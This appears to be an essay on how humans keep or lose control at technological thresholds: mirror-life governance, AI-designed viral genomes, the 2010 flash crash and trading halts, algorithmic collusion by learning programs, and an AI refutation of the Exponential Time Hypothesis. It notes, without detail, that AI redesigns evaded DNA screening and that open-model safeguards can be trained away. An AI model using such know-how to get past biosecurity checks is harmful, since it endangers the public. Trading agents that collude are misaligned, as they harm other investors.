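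On its own, a mirror bacterium would live much as an ordinary one does. Problems would arise when it met other organisms, because biological molecules recognise one another by shape. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares them to hands and gloves, because her left glove won't fit her right hand. The human immune system fights bacteria partly by cutting up their proteins and presenting the pieces to the cells that start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them.

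### The December 2024 warning

The 38 authors came from ten countries and included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and the geneticists George Church and Craig Venter. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they now warned against. Most had doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. People who argue against their own project deserve some extra credence, although these scientists gave up a distant goal and kept the research on mirror molecules that many of them do.

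A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. According to the report, mirror bacteria could survive on simple nutrients that have no handedness, as many common bacteria can, even though many other nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. These simple nutrients are plentiful enough in many environments, including the bodies of animals. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body kills them. If the body failed to recognise mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Livestock, wild animals and crops could be vulnerable for similar reasons. Outdoors, with few natural enemies, mirror bacteria might spread like an invasive species and evolve as they spread.

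The scientists called their analysis uncertain, but wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Their case rests on how large and permanent the damage could be, and how little anyone could do about it afterwards. Researchers could engineer a mirror bacterium to die outside the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive there, or somebody else could remove the safeguard. New medicines might save some patients and crops, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

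Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that no one be allowed to pursue research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that governments prevent the production of a few key precursors, such as a complete mirror genome. They asked for no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, or on most work to build ordinary cells from scratch.

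### Broad agreement and no binding rule

The call spread quickly among scientists. In February 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since an earlier pause in biology signed an appeal not to create mirror life. The Institut Pasteur held a two-day conference in Paris in June, and meetings in Manchester and Washington followed in September. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have either ruled out funding research aimed at mirror life or want the work they fund to avoid enabling it. Britain's public research funder went less far, adding the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

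UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define red lines well before the technology becomes feasible. In February 2026, a Chinese and an American policy organisation jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror organisms.

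This agreement is less independent than it appears from the number of meetings. Eleven of the 38 authors formed the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that promotes discussion of the risks. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold the Washington workshop. It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, an international panel that is drafting recommendations for governments. Still, the panel's four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, who could both influence research in their own institutions.

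As of late 2026, no law or treaty specifically against creating mirror life appears to be in force. At the Washington workshop, whose proceedings are the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the legal scholar Alta Charo pointed out that UNESCO's proposed moratorium has no enforcement mechanism. A ban through the Biological Weapons Convention is one of several ideas under discussion. In October 2026 the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, a scan of emerging issues for the European Commission, still listed the choice of stopping points among the issues to discuss now. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the RAND research institute in November, that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to 30 years. Two of the original signatories had given the same range, so the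 estimate has not visibly changed after two years of rapid progress in AI, though it's unclear whether anyone has recalculated it.

### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to build a mirror bacterium. The two sides disagree about how dangerous one would be and how far short of building one researchers should stop.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater threat. Antibiotics could treat hospital patients but not protect a forest, so much of the warning still holds. His argument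 about immunity addresses the warning's central claim. Researchers can test it with mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work.

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror molecules, has presented the fullest case against early restrictions. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agrees that a ban on creating dangerous organisms of either handedness should be uncontroversial. But he thinks it premature to halt basic research over such a remote possibility, and compares it to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. His group needed nearly four years to make a single fragment of a mirror protein. Since 2016 it has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell, and it is still years from success.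 Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-reproducing cell from its parts. Zhu suggests treating the first such cell as a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to legislate.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of waiting in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They argue that there are few reliable early warnings, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint would be hard to miss, since a laboratory that built a living cell from parts would probably announce it at once. The weak point is his estimate of how much time would remain afterwards, which he infers from how slowly the chemistry goes today.

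The real disagreement between the two sides is over the mirror ribosome. Zhu wants one because it could make large amounts of mirror protein and speed up the search for drugs. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, says the line should not be drawn just before the final bad outcome, because then a small breach is enough to put the world at risk. That seems right, but a ban on mirror ribosomes would deny researchers something they really want, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria holds science back very little.

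Badly drafted bans can also prohibit research they were not meant to cover. Charo told the workshop that, because legislators had defined their terms poorly, early bans on human cloning often covered pure laboratory research, and bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryos. She also said that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled prohibition. Many supporters of the call to stop would accept that description, since they want a permanent prohibition on the finished organism.

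### Two earlier attempts at restraint

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin or for cancer. Laboratories complied, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* traces today's laboratory biosafety levels to that meeting.

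Inf'OGM, a French site critical of genetically modified organisms, complains that the organisers of Asilomar invited no social scientists or philosophers and deliberately limited the discussion to technical risks. The complaint is fair, but the narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree within days. People who had been left out then made their views known elsewhere, and some American states and towns restricted or prohibited the research before the federal government acted. Asilomar shows that scientists will pause research for some months when they expect to resume it, but not that they would give up a field permanently.

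The second attempt concerned heritable gene editing, in which a doctor alters an embryo's DNA so that the child and the child's descendants carry the change. A method called CRISPR had made such editing far easier. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that nobody should go ahead until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. Charo noted that they never defined this agreement. In 2017, by contrast, a National Academies committee that she co-chaired would have allowed trials for serious disease under very strict conditions.

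In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, though doctors already had safe ways to protect children from it. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but no one had stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Charo thinks that a network of regulators, academies and professional societies sharing their concerns might have stopped him beforehand.

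Most scientists condemned He Jiankui, and clinics did not rush to copy him. In one sense the norm survived, but it had failed to prevent the first case. Such a norm can prevent much of the harm even if somebody occasionally breaks it, since each breach affects a few children and their descendants. With mirror bacteria, one breach might cause all the harm that the norm exists to prevent.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Heritable gene editing | Mirror bacteria |
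|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A growing number of laboratories | A skilled researcher with access to a fertility clinic | Nobody yet |
| What they stood to gain | A new field of research, and later an industry | Fame, and perhaps paying parents | Little beyond the achievement itself |
| Substitutes | Few | Testing and selecting embryos, in most cases | Chemical production of mirror molecules |
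| Likely cost of one breach | Uncertain at the time | Harm to particular children and their descendants | Possibly global and permanent |
| Result | Permission under rules | A norm that one scientist broke in 2018 | Restraint, so far without a real test |

### Why restraint has been cheap

Few groups could attempt to make a mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars, and James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate $500 million to $1 billion. A large state could afford that, but a lone scientist like He Jiankui could not. The project would also need many specialists, any of whom could object or tell outsiders about it.

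There is little money to be made from mirror bacteria either. Their main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for drugs, and chemists can make those molecules in other ways. Oehm thinks this makes the debate easier than most, because the benefits come mainly from the molecules, which are not very dangerous, rather than from the bacteria. People who propose a pause in AI development face a harder debate, because much the same systems that bring in the revenue also raise the concern.

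The warning also came early. Scientists had discussed the dangers in print by 1992, and "Confronting risks of mirror life" appeared in 2024, before anyone had built a company, a career or a weapons programme around mirror bacteria. The project lacked what Hughes, writing about electricity systems, called momentum. But the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019.

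Military competition over mirror bacteria should be weak, as Dafoe's account would predict, because a weapon that spreads through the whole living world gives its owner no advantage. But this holds only if governments believe the warning. Kalra and colleagues list three beliefs that could lead somebody to build mirror life anyway: that the scientists are wrong about the danger, that the danger is controllable, or that mirror life would make a controllable weapon. Perrin argues something close to the first in good faith, so a government that wanted to go ahead could cite an existing argument.

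By the counterfactual test, the signatories have probably steered the early stages. If the people who once wanted to build a mirror bacterium still wanted to, some of them would likely have found funding. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be actively working on mirror organisms now. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, but those laboratories may not be working on it currently. However, a mirror bacterium is at least ten years away, so people who hold back today give up nothing they could have had soon, and nobody knows how many would hold back if success were six months away.

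### When a model proposes the genome

AI could change these conditions by making biological work faster and less dependent on rare skill. The clearest demonstration so far involves ordinary viruses rather than mirror life. In September 2025, a team led by Brian Hie at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported the first complete AI-designed viral genomes that worked in the laboratory. The team used Evo, a genome language model, which learns to predict the next letter in the DNA of many organisms, much as a chatbot's model learns from text. It can then write new sequences.

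The researchers chose as their template a small, well-studied virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli* and is harmless to people. Evo produced thousands of candidate genomes. The team selected and tested about 300 of them, and 16 gave working viruses. Some of the 16 grew faster than the natural virus, and a mixture of them overcame *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to it. Doctors might one day use viruses like these against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

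Evo filled only one of the six roles, proposing designs. The researchers set the goal, picked the template, decided which designs to make, and made them. Software helped to sort the candidates, but the decisive check was whether bacteria in a dish died. The team could have stopped at any point, and would have made different viruses, or none, if it had wanted to, so people steered the experiment throughout. But no person wrote the 16 genomes that worked, and nobody could have said beforehand which of the 300 would. The success rate of about one in 19 is low by engineering standards but high enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds at a time.

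Mirror bacteria are a long way from this. A virus borrows the machinery of the cell it infects and can have a tiny genome, while a bacterium needs machinery of its own. The obstacles Zhu describes lie more in chemistry and assembly than in composing a genome, so a model that writes DNA does little to remove them. AI systems that plan experiments, interpret failures and run laboratory equipment could matter more, because they would work on the slow steps that lead Zhu to infer there will be time after his checkpoint.

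If AI made those steps much cheaper, more groups could try, and the cost that now rules out a lone scientist would rule out fewer people. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to have this effect, whatever drives it. There would also be less warning. Ten years between the first ordinary synthetic cell and the first mirror cell would be enough time to negotiate a treaty, but one year would not. AI could also strengthen restraint by finding better ways to make mirror drugs without mirror organisms, or by helping to settle the dispute about immunity, though neither would deter a person who wanted to cause harm.

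### Rebuilding the bottleneck

One reply is that a design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, and that most laboratories buy their DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If all of them did, an attacker with an excellent AI model would still have to get past a person or program that could refuse the order. Screening therefore puts a check between two of the six roles, proposing and carrying out.

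In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening programs often failed to recognise the genes for them. The team worked only on computers and told the makers of the programs before publishing. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. That is a good result, but some versions still get through, and no update helps when a company does not screen at all.

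Mirror DNA may be easier to control than ordinary DNA. Few customers need long stretches of it, so suppliers could refuse any order above a certain length without working out what the sequence does. BBC Science Focus describes a similar proposal, under which mirror DNA with a few genes might stay legal but anything resembling a whole genome, or a large part of one, would not. Adamala and colleagues also suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks. A length limit would have to apply in every country with a capable supplier, and it would be much easier to introduce now, while the trade is small.

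Developers can also build safeguards into the models. Evo's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data to make it less useful for designing such viruses. But they also released the model for anyone to download, and a skilled user could train it further on the missing data. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse requests and watch for suspicious ones, but this protection lasts only until a comparable model is available without those controls.

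Small groups depend on others to fill their orders and supply their models. A government with its own chemists, computers and DNA factories needs much less from outsiders, so these measures can do little more than delay it. Kalra and colleagues therefore give priority to agreement with other scientific powers, above all China, and want work on laws and treaties to start early because it takes so long. They also advise the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. Six of Truman's advisers unsuccessfully asked for much the same promise about the hydrogen bomb.

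## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Scientists have years to argue about mirror bacteria, but on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered faster than anyone could work out why. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news about the companies or the economy explained the fall or the recovery.

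The technological threshold in this case was speed. Exchanges had moved trading from floors to computers that matched orders within milliseconds, so programs could trade with one another many times while a person read a single price. Most of these programs were simple by today's standards. Each did roughly what its owner had programmed it to do, but their interactions produced a crash that no owner wanted.

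### One large order

Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their joint findings are dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. A study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, also titled *The Flash Crash*, quotes the central passages of those findings.

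Share prices had been falling all day on worries about European debt, and the fund company Waddell & Reed wanted protection against a further fall. At 2:32 p.m. in New York it began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so the seller gains when shares fall.

The company used a program set to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had earlier sold as many contracts using a mixture of manual orders and programs that did consider price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

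The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. Other traders bought the falling futures in Chicago and sold shares in New York, which spread the selling to the stock market. By about 2:41 the high-frequency firms held as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell too. In 14 seconds shortly before the low point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading. Their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts, because they were largely trading the same ones among themselves.

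Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME)'s computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

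Some shares fell much further than the index. When futures and share prices plunged, the trading systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell paused, according to SIFMA (2020), the trade association of American securities firms. Some of these firms then withdrew completely because they feared a wider problem. For some shares, the only offers left to buy or sell were at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

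### How selling can feed on itself

The regulators' explanation involves a loop between trading volume and selling, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose ordinary investors trade 1,000 contracts a minute and a program sells 10 percent of the previous minute's volume. Fast traders resell each of its contracts among themselves, so every contract it sells adds 20 to the volume. Buyers who intend to keep their contracts will take up to 200 a minute at the current price, and every further 100 contracts lower the price by a dollar.

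| Minute (invented figures) | Contracts the program sells | Total volume | Price at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 1 | 100 | 3,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 300 | 7,000 | $99 |
| 3 | 700 | 15,000 | $94 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 31,000 | $81 |

The price has fallen by 19 percent although nobody has learned anything new. If each contract the program sells adds only five to the volume, volume rises to 1,500, 1,750 and 1,875 but never reaches 2,000. The program therefore never sells more than 200 contracts a minute, and the price stays at $100.

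The loop runs away only if the program's share of volume, multiplied by the number of times each contract changes hands, is greater than one. For a program set to 9 percent, each contract would have to change hands more than eleven times. Nobody can tell from the program alone whether it is safe to run, because that depends on what other people's programs do with the contracts it sells. Real traders also run out of money and patience, which is why volume in 2010 did not keep growing until the close.

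### The other suspects

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and made up only 1.3 percent of the day's trading and less than 9 percent of trading while the program ran. But much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly, so it was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the middlemen in the E-mini market together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts during the four days they studied, less than a twelfth of the size of the order.

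Many people blamed the high-frequency firms for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with account-level records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted the middlemen by how they had traded on the first three days, then compared, second by second, how their holdings changed with the price. The high-frequency traders' pattern did not change when prices fell on 6 May, but the slower market makers' pattern did. A search for a malfunction in the high-frequency programs would therefore probably have found nothing. But trading behaviour that had been harmless earlier in the week could still do damage on 6 May, because there was a much larger seller in the market.

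In 2015 the American government added a human suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his home in west London. He was a spoofer who placed large orders he intended to cancel, so that other traders would misjudge supply and move the price in his favour. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) he admitted using a program to do this about 14 times on 6 May. While the program was active, its orders made up on average more than 20 percent of all standing offers to sell. He did not admit to causing the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after what the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) describes as extraordinary cooperation with the authorities.

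Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined the full list of standing orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no relationship to where prices went next. They concede that some programs may have been monitoring such orders, which nobody can now check. Sarao also switched on the same program some 3,650 times over several years, and only one of those days had a crash of this kind, which counts against the accusation. He may have made a fragile market slightly worse. Aldrich and colleagues found the regulators' account consistent with the data, though they say any of millions of actions that day might have set off the fall.

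### Whether anyone was in charge

People wrote every program that traded that afternoon, chose its settings and kept the profits. One could therefore argue that human agency was only spread across the roughly 250 firms that, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, traded the E-mini between two and three o'clock. On that view, saying that people lost control repeats Albert Speer's excuse about runaway technology on a smaller scale.

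The counterfactual test gives different results for different people. Waddell & Reed had a large effect on the outcome but could not aim at it. The company could probably have avoided the crash by giving its program a minimum price, but nobody there had reason to think that a crash depended on this setting. The company also wanted to sell at good prices, which the crash prevented.

A single high-frequency firm had less influence. If its owners had told their program to keep buying to calm the market, they would soon have reached the limit of what they could afford to hold. If they had switched the program off, the market would have had one fewer buyer. A firm that permanently slowed its programs would have lost trades to faster rivals, an example within a single industry of the competitive pressure Dafoe describes.

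Regulators and exchanges could do almost nothing between 2:41 and 2:45, because no official can understand a market and issue an order in that time. They could have done a great deal in the preceding years. CME had installed an automatic pause, and if the stock exchanges had agreed on one for individual shares, Accenture would very likely not have traded at a cent. The objection is therefore right that the people who wrote the rules could have had a different market if they had wanted one, but it doesn't hold for the crash itself, when what people wanted had little effect. It also leaves out that firms that profit from speed have a reason to oppose rules that would slow them down.

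### Taking back the power to stop

The United States had introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987. In 2010 the lowest threshold for a halt was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which did not fall that far. Under rules in force since 2013, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, unless the day is nearly over. At 20 percent, the market closes for the rest of the day.

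Pauses for individual shares came much sooner. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. An advisory committee of academics and former regulators later made 14 recommendations. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee wanted to keep the pauses but revise them. Price bands replaced the pauses from 2013. A share can now trade only within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses on every exchange.

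Other rules act before an order reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check each order automatically and block any that exceeds a limit on size or credit. The need for off switches became clear in August 2012, when a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. Exchanges then introduced switches that cancel all of a firm's orders and refuse new ones. Since 2018, the European Union has required trading firms to have their own off switch.

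In terms of the six roles, people had lost the power to stop because they were too slow to use it. They regained it by deciding in advance when trading should stop and having a machine carry that out. This is also delegation, but a narrow kind, because the machine applies a number that people chose and can change.

### Why a halt works, and when it doesn't

The CME needed very little information to trigger its pause. Many investors leave orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computer checked whether a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. If so, it stopped all trades for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a single price at which trading restarted.

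The computer paused trading without any information about Waddell & Reed, Sarao or the high-frequency firms. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation of the crash, and scholars were still arguing about it six years later, but the pause worked on the day because it gave potential buyers time to see that the price was low for no good reason. A pause can't do this when there is a good reason for the fall. In March 2020 market-wide halts stopped American trading on four days, but prices kept falling for some days afterwards because the pandemic had given investors a real reason to sell.

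Aldrich and colleagues question whether the pause alone caused the recovery, even in 2010. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later during the crash, so some traders were looking at old prices without knowing it. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices to trust. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. Because the two changes came so close together on a single day, it may be impossible to separate their effects.

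A halt also depends on three features of the market:

- **A central venue.** The E-mini trades on one electronic platform, so one computer could stop all of it. Shares trade in many places at once. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to other exchanges that had not slowed down. Pauses for single shares became effective only when they applied everywhere.
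- **A safe stopped state.** Hardly anyone is worse off after five seconds without a futures price, whereas an aircraft can't pause in mid-air. Longer or more frequent halts can do harm even in a market. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused individual securities nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds when some of the shares inside them were not trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days, during which investors appear to have rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them.
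- **Reversible trades.** The exchanges could undo the worst sales because a trade is an entry in a record. Even so, an investor who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back, because the limit was 60 percent. Traders who could not predict which deals would stand had another reason to stop buying.

The pause also depended on a measurable trigger. A price that drops in seconds is easy to detect, but programs can distort a market without any sudden price change.

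### Programs that learn not to compete

The programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, records how much profit each brings and gradually favours the most profitable ones. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs of this kind learned to keep prices above the competitive level when they set prices for competing sellers in a simulation. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both raised their prices again. Nobody had programmed them to punish a rival, and they could communicate only through their prices.

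Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* whether the same thing could happen in financial markets. They simulated a market in which several learning programs had private information about an asset's value. A program that trades heavily on such information moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for everyone who has it. The programs learned to trade less heavily, and together they earned more than they would have by competing, "without agreement, communication, or intent." This hurts other investors because prices carry less information and it becomes harder to trade without moving them.

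The researchers found two ways in which this happens. In the first, each program trades cautiously until the price moves in a way that suggests a rival is trading aggressively, and then it trades aggressively itself for a while. This works only where prices reveal enough about what rivals are doing. In the second, which involves no threats, a program may try an aggressive strategy, lose money through bad luck and never try it again. If it is lucky instead, it keeps using the strategy and soon learns its true value. Only the errors caused by bad luck last, so programs that learn in the same way all drift towards caution. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey from September 2026, calls this "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in efficient markets.

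Brown (2025) objected in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires a secret agreement. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and the point matters in court because laws against cartels usually require some kind of agreement. But other investors lose the same amount of money whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

Learning programs do not always collude. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) describes simulated market makers, programs that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. One of them, trained directly against a rival, took much of the rival's business and narrowed that difference, which benefits other traders. The results suggest that a program's behavior depends a lot on the goal its designers give it, so people may still have an important role. However, all of these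 experiments used simulated markets, so they can't show how often real trading programs collude.

Trading halts don't protect against this kind of collusion, because prices stay stable. An owner whose program has learned to hold back sees steady profits and has little reason to investigate them. By the counterfactual test, no owner chose the collusion, but together they could end it by training their programs differently. A regulator would have to detect the collusion before it could end it.

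### What regulators now say about AI agents

The Bank of England has quickly begun to voice more concern about AI in markets. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was simulating herding, in which many AI agents buy or sell the same thing at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find a buyer or seller (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

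Herding is the danger most like the crash of 2010. A market can reach sensible prices even when individual traders are foolish, as long as their mistakes are independent and cancel out. But agents that run on the same model or learned from similar data may make the same mistake at once. In 2010, trading programs from many firms were enough to empty the market of buyers. If a few AI companies supply the models behind most trading, hundreds of firms could in effect be acting on the same judgement.

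In *Agents of change*, a speech of June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that having a person approve every action is "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reports. The Bank is considering circuit breakers or off switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty agents threatened it. It is also exploring whether the goals that firms give their agents could include the public interest, according to extracts published by the law firm Burges Salmon. That could help with quiet collusion, which a trading halt would not catch, although a firm whose agent gave up profit for the market's sake might lose business to one whose agent did not.

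Breeden also spoke about agents that make payments for shoppers and merchants. An automatic stop would be harder to build for these payments because they run through many banks and card networks, and no single computer can pause them all. People would also still need to buy food and pay wages while experts looked for the fault. Once a seller has shipped the goods, cancelling the payment only moves the loss to somebody else.

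## The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by AI in October 2026

In October 2026, AI models at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Experts had failed to do this for 27 years, and computer scientists had built hundreds of other results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. The technological threshold here was the ability to settle a famous open question without a person supplying the main idea.

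### A puzzle about dinner guests

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each variable in the puzzle can be true or false, and each clause joins three variables, or their opposites, with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true at once. Suppose a host may invite Ana, Ben and Carla and has to satisfy three clauses:

- Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carla comes.
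- Ana stays away, or Ben stays away, or Carla comes.
- Ana stays away, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away.

This puzzle has a solution, because all three clauses are true if only Ben comes. Each clause excludes one of the eight possible guest lists. The first is false if nobody comes, the second if Ana and Ben come without Carla, and the third if Ana and Carla come without Ben.

A person can check the eight possible lists for three guests by hand. Each extra guest doubles the number of lists, so n guests give 2^n. A computer testing a trillion lists a second would need about 40 billion years to check them all for 100 guests. Better algorithms skip most of the lists, but even the best ones known before October 2026 took about 31 percent longer with each added guest.

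Computer scientists care about 3-SAT because a computer can rewrite so many other problems as 3-SAT puzzles, including many in scheduling, packing and route planning. These problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, such as n^2 or n^3 steps. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can also find the solutions in polynomial time.

### What the hypothesis ruled out

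Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It holds that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn). The constant could be as small as 0.01, in which case the running time might double only with every hundred variables, but no algorithm could avoid exponential growth.

A 2^(o(n)) algorithm refutes the hypothesis because, for every positive c, it takes less time than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. Here o(n) stands for any quantity that shrinks towards zero as a share of n as n grows. For example, the square root of n is a tenth of n when n is 100 and a thousandth of n when n is a million.

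*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time that OpenAI proved. Apart from a polynomial factor, the time is 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). Here log n is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to n, so log 65,536 is 16 and log log 65,536 is 4. The table sets the constant to 1 for illustration.

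| Variables (n) | log n | log log n | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 16 | 4 | n |
| 2^256 | 256 | 8 | n/2 |
| 2^65,536 | 65,536 | 16 | n/16 |

With 65,536 variables, the exponent is 65,536 × 4/4 = 65,536, so the running time given by the formula is no better than that of trying every combination. The exponent falls to half of n, the number of variables, only when n has 78 digits.

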